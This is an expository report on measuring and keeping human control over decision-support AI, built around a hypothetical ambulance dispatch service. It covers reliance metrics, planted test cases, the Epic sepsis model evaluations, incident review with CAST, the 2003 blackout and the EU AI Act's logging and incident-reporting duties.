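The main objection to explanations is that they make people more confident without improving their judgment. Miller cites research in which people who received explanations felt they understood the system and became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Bansal and colleagues' results also support this objection. In the maze experiments, however, the written directions were hard to use but did not increase overreliance, so an unhelpful explanation does not always persuade people.

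Fluent language models make the objection more pressing, but the evidence about them is indirect. In the trial that gave some doctors flawed advice from ChatGPT, both groups had the chatbot, so the results cannot separate the effect of its reasoning from the effect of its wrong answers. In a later trial, traffic-light ratings shown with a reminder about accuracy helped doctors. It is uncertain how much the ratings themselves contributed, though a colour takes much less effort to check than a paragraph.

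A persuasive explanation can look successful even when it leads operators to catch fewer errors. Suppose Westbay tries two explanation designs. The first makes operators more inclined to accept every recommendation, so the share of wrong recommendations they catch falls from 60% to 50%, and the share of sound ones they reject falls from 5% to 3%. The second helps them recognise errors, so they catch 75% of wrong recommendations and still reject 5% of sound ones.

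| Explanation | Wrong recommendations missed (of 20) | Sound recommendations rejected (of 980) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| Persuasive | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| Informative | 5 | 49 | 54 |

Operators make the fewest mistakes overall with the persuasive design because most recommendations are sound, but they miss twice as many wrong recommendations as they do with the informative design. The persuasive design leaves d′, which measures how well operators tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, at about 1.9, while the informative design raises it to about 2.3. If each doubted recommendation leads to a one-minute call and each missed wrong one causes a 15-minute delay, the informative design adds 25 minutes of calls a day and saves 75 minutes of delay.

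### A test before deployment

A useful test would therefore report results for wrong and sound recommendations separately. Westbay could ask 20 operators to each judge 40 past cases with the explanation and 40 different ones without it, at their normal pace, with the order and choice of cases randomised. If the recommendations were wrong in eight cases in each set, the test would produce 160 judgements of wrong recommendations under each condition. If those judgements were independent, the test would have about a four in five chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%.

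The wrong cases should include some where the explanation sounds convincing, such as the General with its out-of-date status. If the explanations exposed every error, the test would have the same advantage as the maze experiments. Westbay could also add a third set of 40 cases with filler text, such as "selected using current operational data". If the filler raised acceptance as much as the real explanation did, the explanation probably works by persuasion.

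To pass the test, the explanation would have to help operators catch clearly more errors without making them reject many more sound recommendations or fall behind on their calls. Even then, operators may use it less at work, where errors are much rarer than in the test.

An explanation that fails the test should be removed from the dispatcher's screen, but it can stay in the investigator's record. If each took five seconds to read, the operators would spend 83 minutes a day on text that did not help them.

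## Measuring whether people are in control

A test before deployment shows how well operators judge recommendations that day, but Westbay then has to find out whether they still judge them well months later, on ordinary shifts. It can learn little about this from the figures that are easiest to collect, such as the software's accuracy and the share of recommendations that operators accept.

### Four measurements

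Westbay needs to keep four measurements apart:

- **The model's accuracy** is the share of recommendations that are right before anyone looks at them. At Westbay it is 98%.
- **The joint result** is the share of final decisions that are right once people have accepted or rejected the advice. With 8 missed errors and 49 needless rejections, it is 94.3%.
- **The quality of reliance** is how well people tell good advice from bad. Westbay's operators have a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 5%.
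- **The service outcome** is what happens to the public, such as the time between an emergency call and the patient's arrival at a hospital that can treat them.

The service outcome matters most, but it is a poor measure of whether operators are in control. Suppose each wrong recommendation they miss delays a patient by 15 minutes. If they caught none of the day's 20 errors, the delays would total 300 minutes, or an average of 18 seconds for each of the 1,000 recommendations. If they caught 60%, the average would be about 7 seconds. Heavy rain could easily change journey times by more than that 11-second difference, so the average would not show that the operators had stopped checking.

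Outcomes can even improve as people lose control. If a new version of the model made only five errors a day and operators accepted everything unread, five errors would reach patients instead of eight. The service would look better until a data feed froze and operators accepted the resulting errors too. Savings like those the FAA published for SMART also don't show whether people were in control, because they come from recommendations that people used.

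### Two teams with the same override rate

Managers often use the override rate because the software logs every rejection. Suppose two Westbay teams each receive 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 5 |
| Sound recommendations rejected (of 980) | 49 | 56 |
| Total overrides | 61 | 61 |
| Override rate | 6.1% | 6.1% |
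| Catch rate | 60% | 25% |
| False rejection rate | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| d′ | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Both teams override 61 recommendations (6.1%), but Team B lets 15 errors through and Team A lets through 8. Rejecting 61 recommendations at random would catch about one error, so Team B has some ability to spot errors, though much less than Team A.

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. The rate may rise because the model has got worse, operators have become more suspicious, or the model has started giving sound advice that looks odd. A sudden change is still a reason to investigate. But to fill in the first two rows of the table, someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong.

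### Did the advice change anyone's mind?

Catch rates leave out what people would have done without the advice. A dispatcher who accepts a recommendation to use St Anne's may have learned something from it, or may have been about to choose St Anne's anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that separate these cases:

- **Relative AI reliance:** when a person's first choice is wrong and the advice is right, how often the person switches to the advice.
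- **Relative self-reliance:** when a person's first choice is right and the advice is wrong, how often the person keeps their own choice.

Both require the person to record a first choice before the advice appears. Without it, nobody can tell whether the person accepted correct advice through good judgement or would have made the same choice anyway, as Raees and Papangelis explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

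Suppose Westbay's dispatchers work through 200 past cases in this way.

| First choice | Recommendation | Cases | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 3 |

Relative AI reliance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The catch rate is lower, at 18 out of 40, or 45%, because it also includes the 15 cases in which the dispatcher's first choice was wrong. The remedy depends on where people go wrong. If they give up correct choices, a better display or more training may help them keep those choices. If their first choices are also wrong, they need better information.

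The stroke case belongs in the last row. The dispatcher saw the same out-of-date status as the software and would probably have chosen the General without its advice. Schemmer's measures exclude such cases, but an older, simpler method counts them as over-reliance. Westbay should report the catch rate alongside Schemmer's measures because the figures could otherwise omit its worst failures.

Recording first choices also lets evaluators compare the joint result with each party working alone. In this example, the dispatchers alone were right in 145 cases, the software in 160 and the two together in 168. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right in 185. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a fairer benchmark, the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the two judgements. It is fairer because it would be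 unreasonable to blame the dispatcher when nothing in either judgement shows which one is right.

Having staff record their own choice before seeing each recommendation would take too much time, so Westbay should do it only in occasional sessions. The results may overstate how well staff reject wrong suggestions in normal work, because committing to an answer first can itself make people accept fewer of them, as it did in Buçinca's experiment.

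Asking operators how much they trust the system is no substitute for measuring what they do. Raees and Papangelis note that people may express high trust in a system because it agrees with them. They reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance by what people did, and in 20 of these the participants were lay people or crowd workers. These behavioral measures make sense for a control room, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work there.

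### Planted test cases

A dispatcher at Westbay receives about two wrong recommendations a day, and nobody may recognise them as wrong until much later, if ever. Airport security has a more extreme version of this problem, because a screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Threat image projection deals with it by inserting a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software displays a message that the threat was artificial if the screener flags the bag, and reports a miss if the screener lets it pass. Over many bags, the airport learns what share of the planted threats its screeners find.

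Westbay could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, but with more danger. A planted bomb does not exist, whereas an ambulance that follows a planted recommendation goes to the wrong place with a real patient on board. Several safeguards are therefore necessary:

- The software holds every planted recommendation back from the crew. If the operator accepts it, the correct one replaces it immediately.
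- Planting stops automatically if the software that holds the messages back fails a check, or if the control room is busy or working in fallback.
- Live planting uses only calls that can safely wait a minute, such as routine transfers between hospitals.
- Operators and their representatives know about the scheme in advance, though not when a test will come. Each operator learns the result straight after the decision.
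- The log marks planted cases, so that the vendor does not train the model on them and an investigator does not mistake them for real errors.

Operators must not come to expect the software to stop a bad recommendation after they accept it. The immediate message helps because it reports the acceptance as a miss. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are all absurd, such as a maternity case sent to an eye hospital, the catch rate will be high but won't show whether operators would catch real errors. Some should look ordinary on the screen, as the General did.

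### How many cases are enough?

Suppose operators catch 60% of the planted errors. The uncertainty in that figure depends on how many there were.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

One planted error per operator per day would give Westbay 100 cases in ten days. That is enough to detect a very large drop, since about 30 cases per team would usually show the gap between Team A and Team B. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 390 cases each before and after the fall. The intervals assume that the cases are independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger when a few operators supply most of them.

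An operator would see about 20 planted errors in a month of working days. One who caught 12 might have a true catch rate from 39% to 78%, a range far too wide to justify a warning or a bonus. Individual results should go to the operator and a trainer to guide practice.

Ten planted errors a day would also raise the share of wrong recommendations that operators see from 2% to about 3%. People who see errors more often may look harder for them, so the catch rate measured with planted errors is probably somewhat higher than it would be without them. If planting makes people more careful, that is a reason to continue it, but managers should not assume the catch rate would stay the same if planting stopped.

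### Simulators and blind second review

It is too dangerous to plant errors in live cases involving strokes, cardiac arrests or transfers of patients on ventilators. These cases can be tested in a simulator, where a trainer can record operators' first choices and time every step. Operators will expect trouble because they know they are in a simulator, so their catch rate there is best read as a measure of how well they can catch errors when alert.

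In a blind second review, an experienced dispatcher judges a real past case using only the information available at the time. The reviewer doesn't see the AI's recommendation or the colleague's decision, since either might lead them to the same mistake. Another person then compares the answers and uses the patient's outcome to settle disagreements.

This method is slow because reviewers must check many sound decisions to find the missed errors. Over 30 days, Westbay's operators override 1,830 recommendations and accept 28,170. Suppose reviewers check all the overrides and find that 360 were correct. They also check a random 3,000 of the acceptances and find 26 errors, which suggests about 244 missed errors among all the acceptances. The estimated catch rate is 360 out of 604, or 60%, with an interval of about 50% to 69%. At three minutes a case, the review takes about 240 hours. Using a hundred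 planted cases gives an equally precise estimate and takes only a few hours.

But blind review can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Westbay already checks 35 unreferred recommendations each morning to see whether the software is calibrated. If the reviewers did these checks blind, they would also find new errors to add to the planted set.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of misleading figures comes from hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American vendor of patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. When the score passes a level the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment.

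Researchers usually judge such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

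The model raised alerts in 18% of those stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted 183 patients whom the alerts were most likely to have helped, because they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. That is about one for every 38 stays with an alert. If staff reassessed patients at every alert, they would have to do 109 assessments to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

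University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. According to Healthcare IT News's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses. That would reduce the burden, but the model would miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed.

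University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study there that examined the timing more closely, using records of 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole stay. That fell to 62% when they included only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than a coin toss, when they included only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered, so the 87% figure would give a hospital too high an estimate of what the software contributed.

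### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the second version did better than the first at all four health systems studied. Its AUC there was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported.

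Two more evaluations followed within months. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested the untuned version at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, also without showing clinicians the scores.

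| | Four US health systems | Mass General Brigham | Tufts Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits or stays | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Tuned to local patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUC per visit or stay | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AUC per prediction | 0.75 to 0.86 (next 4 hours) | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

The two rows of AUCs differ because the first uses one score for each stay, usually the highest, while the second uses every prediction. Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the second is closer to their experience. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted by stay, but 24 when they counted by prediction. At the second rate, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 24 times out of 25 but would miss every true sepsis alert.

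Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. In the four health systems, muting for eight hours would have greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the rest would still have been false. At Tufts, muting reduced the AUC per prediction to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

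These studies measured the model's performance, but none recorded whether clinicians dismissed the right alerts. Trials of other sepsis alerts have measured whether patients were treated sooner, with mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The system in that trial notified a pharmacist as well as flagging the record, so much of the benefit may have come from involving a second person who could act. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial by Scott and colleagues in which visible alerts for septic shock made almost no difference to early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%).

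### Differences between sites, and drift

The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varies between hospitals, so a single national figure would have misled most customers. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, one of the four health systems needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. Accuracy also varies between departments. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found a per-prediction AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care.

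Westbay should likewise report its catch rate for each hospital and each type of call. An overall rate of 60% could combine one error caught out of five at the General with 11 out of 15 across the other three hospitals. The separate rates would be less precise, because 100 planted cases split evenly among four hospitals leave only 25 for each, and a rate of 60% would then be uncertain by almost 20 percentage points either way.

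Drift can make the results of a careful local test outdated within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 patient with the fourth week after that patient arrived. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many.

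The researchers did not check the model's accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been justified. But staff still had to respond to them. The share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the pandemic reached these hospitals. A limit of 13% would have triggered a warning in the third week after the first COVID-19 patient, and Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth. Such a limit is a useful early signal because hospitals can apply it without knowing which patients have sepsis.

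### Time to intervene and workload

A rejection that comes too late should count as a miss. If Westbay's operators reject 12 of 20 wrong recommendations, but three of those rejections reach the crew after it arrives at the wrong hospital, the catch rate is 9 out of 20, or 45%. An average response time would not show this, because many quick rejections can offset a few that come too late. Westbay should report the share of justified rejections that came in time to change the result.

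Workload needs to be measured per person per hour, because a daily total doesn't show when fewer people are sharing the work. On an ordinary day, ten operators share 1,000 recommendations, and each receives 12 or 13 an hour. If four operators are away and the number of calls stays the same, the other six each receive about 21 an hour, or one every 2.9 minutes, but the daily total is still 1,000.

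### Who computes, checks and sees each measure

Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as observation against benchmarks such as performance thresholds set beforehand. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the example of a fictional operator that sets performance thresholds for a generator-maintenance tool before deciding whether to recommend the tool. An organisation that sets its thresholds after seeing the results can choose ones it has already met.

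The limits below are invented. The person who runs the tool computes most of the measures, so somebody else has to check them.

| Measure | Who computes it | Who checks it | Who sees it | Breach that suspends the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy, by hospital and type of call | System manager, from reviewed cases | Compliance officers, who review a sample again | Both organisations and the vendor | A recurring error that could cause serious harm |
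| Drift | System manager and vendor, separately | Compliance officers, who compare the two results | Supervisors, managers and the vendor | Twice the usual error rate over a week |
| Joint result | System manager | Compliance officers | Managers of both organisations | Worse decisions over a month than operators make without the tool |
| Catch rate and false rejection rate | System manager, from planted cases | Compliance officers, who choose some of the cases | Operators, as group results, and managers | Fewer than 40 of the last 100 planted errors caught |
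| Time to intervene | System manager, from the log | Supervisors | Operators and managers | More than a quarter of a week's justified rejections too late |
| Recommendations per operator | The software, every hour | Supervisors | Everyone in the control room | More than 25 an hour each, for half an hour |
| Service outcome | Each organisation, for its own part | The other organisation | The public | None by itself, but a decline starts a review |

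The limit of 40 out of 100 allows for chance variation. If the true catch rate were still 60%, operators would almost never catch fewer than 40, but if it had dropped to 35%, they would do so about five times in six.

A breach suspends only the function concerned. Suspension can make overload worse because manual work is slower. When the problem is overload, the supervisor should therefore first suspend recommendations for routine transfers and postpone those transfers.

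### Targets that reward acceptance or speed

Managers who have paid for a tool want people to use it. Suppose Westbay sets a target of 97% acceptance, so that operators may reject only 30 recommendations a day instead of 61. If their ability to spot errors stays the same, they can meet the target only by rejecting just the recommendations they doubt most. They would then reject about 21 sound recommendations and 9 wrong ones. The monthly report would show improved adoption, but operators would catch only 45% of wrong recommendations, down from 60%.

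Operators can also meet the target without following the advice. A dispatcher might press "accept" and then redirect the crew by radio. The patient reaches the right hospital, but the log records the recommendation as correct, and the vendor may train the next version on that record.

Speed targets reduce checking more directly. If a ten-second target left operators time to fully check only one recommendation in ten, their catch rate would fall from 60% to 36%, based on the earlier figures for full checks and glances. Speed does matter to a patient in an ambulance, so Westbay should measure the time from the emergency call to the start of the right treatment. A one-minute telephone call that prevents a 15-minute detour would then count as a gain.

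A target for the catch rate needs a limit on false rejections, because otherwise operators could meet it by rejecting anything slightly unusual. Operators may also learn to recognise the planted cases, so the compliance officers should replace these cases regularly and compare the results with those of blind review. If Westbay pays the vendor a fee for each accepted recommendation, the contract also gives the vendor a financial incentive to design a screen that discourages doubt.

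## Reviewing incidents that involve a recommendation

A catch rate shows how often operators miss errors, but not why an operator missed a particular one. The stroke patient reached St Anne's 15 minutes later than he could have. The software's log of his case might show only that the system recommended the General at 14:05 and the dispatcher accepted.

That line has at least three possible explanations. The software may have ranked the hospitals correctly using false data. It may have had a fault that made it recommend a hospital it had listed as closed. Or the screen may have shown a warning that the dispatcher ignored. Westbay would need a faster status feed in the first case, a software repair in the second and perhaps better training in the third. A reviewer who has only the output therefore cannot tell what to fix.

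### The decision record

A wrong output often does harm only after someone acts on it. Infor.pl's *AI popełniła poważny błąd*, a Polish guide to the AI Act, therefore advises reviewers to find out what data the system received, what it produced, who saw the result, how they interpreted it and what they did next. For Westbay, that means keeping six things for every recommendation.

| What to record | In the stroke case | What a reviewer can learn |
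|---|---|---|
| Inputs, each with its source and time | The General open to stroke patients, as of 13:45 | Whether the data was false or out of date |
| Model version and settings | The version and warning limits in use at 14:05 | Whether an update or a changed setting affected the advice |
| The recommendation and the options behind it | The General first, St Anne's second | Whether the software considered the right answer |
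| What the screen showed | An image of the dispatcher's display | Whether the dispatcher could have seen the problem |
| The person's action and its timing | Accepted after 12 seconds, with no call to the hospital | How the dispatcher checked the advice |
| Messages between organisations | Calls, radio traffic and status changes since 13:50 | Who knew about the scanner and whom they told |

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI an identity in the log separate from those of users and other machines. Without a separate identity, a reviewer might not be able to tell whether the dispatcher or the software changed a destination. Their list doesn't include screen images or telephone calls. Storing screen images would cost little. If each image takes 200 kilobytes, 1,000 images a day fill about 73 gigabytes a year. The images contain patients' details,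 though, so Westbay has to restrict who can open them.

A record also has to be retrievable. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies have a policy on keeping logs but no proof that it covers a particular AI system. Westbay could have the system manager rebuild one randomly chosen old recommendation from its record each month, which could reveal problems before an accident.

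### A review, step by step

Suppose the stroke incident happened after Westbay had assigned everyone's duties, but before it added a check on the age of a hospital's status.

The review starts with preserving the evidence. That day, the system manager copies the logs, the stored inputs, the model version and the recordings of calls, and stops any automatic deletion. A supervisor can suspend recommendations for stroke patients immediately, but the vendor should not repair the software until the copies have been made. The reviewers interview the people involved separately, before those people read the logs, because knowing how a case ended changes what people remember of it.

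Next, the reviewers put everyone's records into one timeline.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13:45 | The feed lists the General as open to stroke patients | Hospital group's feed |
| 13:50 | The scanner breaks down | General's equipment log |
| 13:53 | The site manager telephones the scanner's maker | General's telephone log |
| 13:58 | A crew leaving the General mentions the scanner to another crew | Ambulance radio recording |
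| 14:05 | The dispatcher accepts the General | Vendor's log |
| 14:14 | The ambulance arrives at the General | Vehicle tracker |
| 14:24 | It leaves for St Anne's | Vehicle tracker |
| 14:36 | It reaches St Anne's | Vehicle tracker |

Neither organisation could build this table alone. It shows that two ambulance crews knew about the scanner seven minutes before the recommendation, which nobody in the control room had realised. The finding holds only if the clocks agree. If the radio recorder was ten minutes slow, the crews actually spoke at 14:08, too late to help the dispatcher.

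The reviewers then replay the case by running the stored inputs through the stored version of the model. If the software chooses the General again, it worked as designed. If they change only the General's status to closed and the software chooses St Anne's, the false status explains the error. Replay is less conclusive with a large language model because, as CISA and its partners note, engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. Reviewers would have to run such a case many times and compare the results with the original.

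The reviewers then test whether a competent colleague with the same display would have caught the error. Westbay's own staff have probably heard about the case, so the reviewers borrow ten experienced dispatchers from another of the vendor's customers. Each works through 30 old cases at normal speed, including the stroke case, without knowing which one went wrong. If none of the ten questions the choice of the General, Westbay can be 95% confident that fewer than about 26% of such dispatchers would have questioned it. If another ten see the same screen with "status 20 minutes old" added and seven of them call the hospital, the display was a large part of the problem.

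People look harder for errors in a test than at work, so reviewers learn more if all ten colleagues miss the error than if two or three catch it. The test also lets reviewers compare the dispatcher's 12 seconds with the colleagues' times. Twelve seconds may sound careless to a reviewer who knows about the scanner, but perhaps all ten took about as long. A review that skips this comparison can easily turn the dispatcher into a moral crumple zone.

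### Tracing the causes with CAST

Finding that ten colleagues make the same mistake clears the dispatcher, but it doesn't explain how the mistake became so easy to make. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) for this part of a review. Many investigators trace a chain of events back to a "root cause", often the last person who acted. Leveson instead treats an accident as a failure of control. People, organisations and machines should together keep an operation within safe limits, and the analyst asks why they did not.

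Her 2019 handbook divides the work into five parts:

1. Describe the loss, the hazard that led to it and the safety limit that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure, which consists of everyone and everything that directs part of the operation and the information each receives back.
3. Ask what each part of the structure was responsible for, what it did and why that seemed right at the time.
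4. Look for weaknesses that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication or a slow change in working habits.
5. Recommend changes and check that they work.

In the stroke case, the loss was 15 minutes of treatment time. The hazard was an ambulance taking a stroke patient to a hospital that could not scan him. The safety limit required crews to take stroke patients only to hospitals with a working scanner.

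| Part of the structure | Responsibility | Information available | Why it did not prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site manager at the General | Correct the status and call the coordinator | Knew that the scanner had failed | Was moving two patients who needed scans, and could change the status only from an office computer |
| Site manager's deputy | Take over those duties | None | Had been covering a short-staffed ward since noon |
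| Hospital coordinator | Tell dispatchers what each hospital can treat | The same status feed | Nobody called |
| Dispatcher | Choose among the open hospitals | A screen with no status times | Had no reason to doubt the General |
| Vendor | Design a usable screen | Knew that the feed refreshed every 30 minutes | The contract required it to record the times of inputs, but not to display them |
| Managers of both organisations | Pay for staff and the feed | Monthly average journey times | Had postponed a faster feed and saw no reports of wrong statuses |

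This traces the error to staffing, design and the contract. The fourth part of the analysis shows a weakness that is not in any of the rows. Five times in the previous three months, dispatchers had happened to call a hospital, found that its status was wrong and changed the destination. Those patients arrived on time, so nobody reported the problem.

Each correction then needs an owner, a date and a test.

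| Correction | Owner | Due | How Westbay checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the hospital if a stroke destination's status is over 15 minutes old | Ambulance supervisor | Same day | A sample of recorded calls |
| Keep the deputy free for site duties on every shift | General's director | Next week's rota | Unannounced calls to the deputy |
| Let site managers change a status from a mobile phone | Hospital group's system manager for the feed | Two weeks | A timed drill |
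| Show the age of each status on the dispatcher's screen | Vendor, at the joint system manager's request | Six weeks, including tests | The colleague test again |
| Add the display of input times to the contract | Managers of both organisations | Three months | Compliance officers read the new terms |

Reviewers can quickly spot gaps in such a list by comparing it with the layers that Gaube and colleagues describe. The telephone call helps operators in real time, the new screen is a systemic change and the contract is a compliance measure. If the list had only real-time measures, dispatchers would have to make up for a bad display indefinitely.

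CAST takes many hours, and two teams may draw the control structure differently. There is also little direct evidence that organisations using it have fewer accidents than those using other methods. Reviewers can list so many causes that nobody feels responsible for any of them, which is why the owners and dates matter. CAST also does not rule out individual fault. If the screen had shown a clear warning that nine of ten colleagues acted on, the reviewers would have to ask why this dispatcher did not.

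### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without power. The operators' software was conventional and made no recommendations, but they relied on its alarms. The investigation shows that a reviewer who looked only at the software or only at the people would miss a lot.

FirstEnergy, a utility in Akron, ran its control room on a General Electric program called XA/21. At 14:14 the program's alarm function stopped without any sign of failure, and the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm to match the report. The main alarm server failed at 14:41. Its backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later.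 FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server but did not tell the operators about the failure or ask them whether the alarms worked. At about 15:42, after 88 minutes without alarms, the operators realised that the alarm function had failed. By then three high-voltage lines had touched trees and disconnected.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw grid reliability across the region, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy's operators. MISO had a program that estimated the state of the network and tested what would happen if another line failed. Around midday it produced bad results because its data on one line was wrong. An analyst corrected the data but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. Missing data on a second line then caused further trouble, and the program was not fully working again until 16:04. Two minutes later another FirstEnergy line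 disconnected, and the failure spread across the north-east within minutes.

Finding the software fault took much longer. GE's engineers and outside consultants went through the code for weeks but could not reproduce the failure. According to Kevin Poulsen's 2004 account for SecurityFocus, they succeeded about eight weeks after the blackout by inserting delays while feeding alarms into the program. The fault was a race condition, in which two processes could write to the same data at the same moment, and it sent the alarm function into an endless loop. The window for it lasted only milliseconds, and GE said it had never occurred in about three million hours of operation at its customers.

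No utility could have found that fault from its own logs. But GE's analysis could not explain why the computer staff had not spoken to the operators, why the trees had grown into the lines or why MISO's program was off. A joint US-Canadian task force combined these causes in one account. Its final report, in April 2004, concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time.

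The task force made 46 recommendations. The first was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties, and the US Congress did so in 2005. The task force also recommended better tree trimming, operator training, real-time tools and emergency communication, and a standing plan for investigating future blackouts. It wanted recorders to have synchronised clocks because its investigators had to work through thousands of data items to establish the order of events.

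### What the AI Act requires

The task force had to reconstruct its evidence from whatever the companies had kept. The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk AI systems. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It sets detailed minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record. A vendor might therefore comply without storing what the dispatcher's screen showed, so Westbay has to ask for that in the contract.

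According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the vendor must keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control. This minimum is short compared with the three years an injured person generally has under the Product Liability Directive to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

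The Act also requires reports of "serious incidents", which include death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* stresses that the harm may be indirect, as when a recommendation sets off a chain of human decisions. The dispatcher's acceptance of the recommendation would therefore not exclude the stroke case, which could well count if the delay left the patient with a serious disability.

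Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the vendor first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the vendor, the vendor's reporting rules apply to the deployer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out those rules. The vendor must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one (for a death, as soon as it suspects one), and in any event within these limits after becoming aware of the incident:

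| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The vendor may submit an incomplete first report, which matters because the search for GE's fault took far longer than 15 days. The vendor must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the tool is dangerous, Westbay can suspend the function while the vendor preserves a copy and sends the notice.

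Under Article 73, some vendors have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This applies if the system is listed in Annex III and EU law already imposes equivalent reporting rules on its vendor, or if the system is a medical device. These vendors report other incidents through existing channels.

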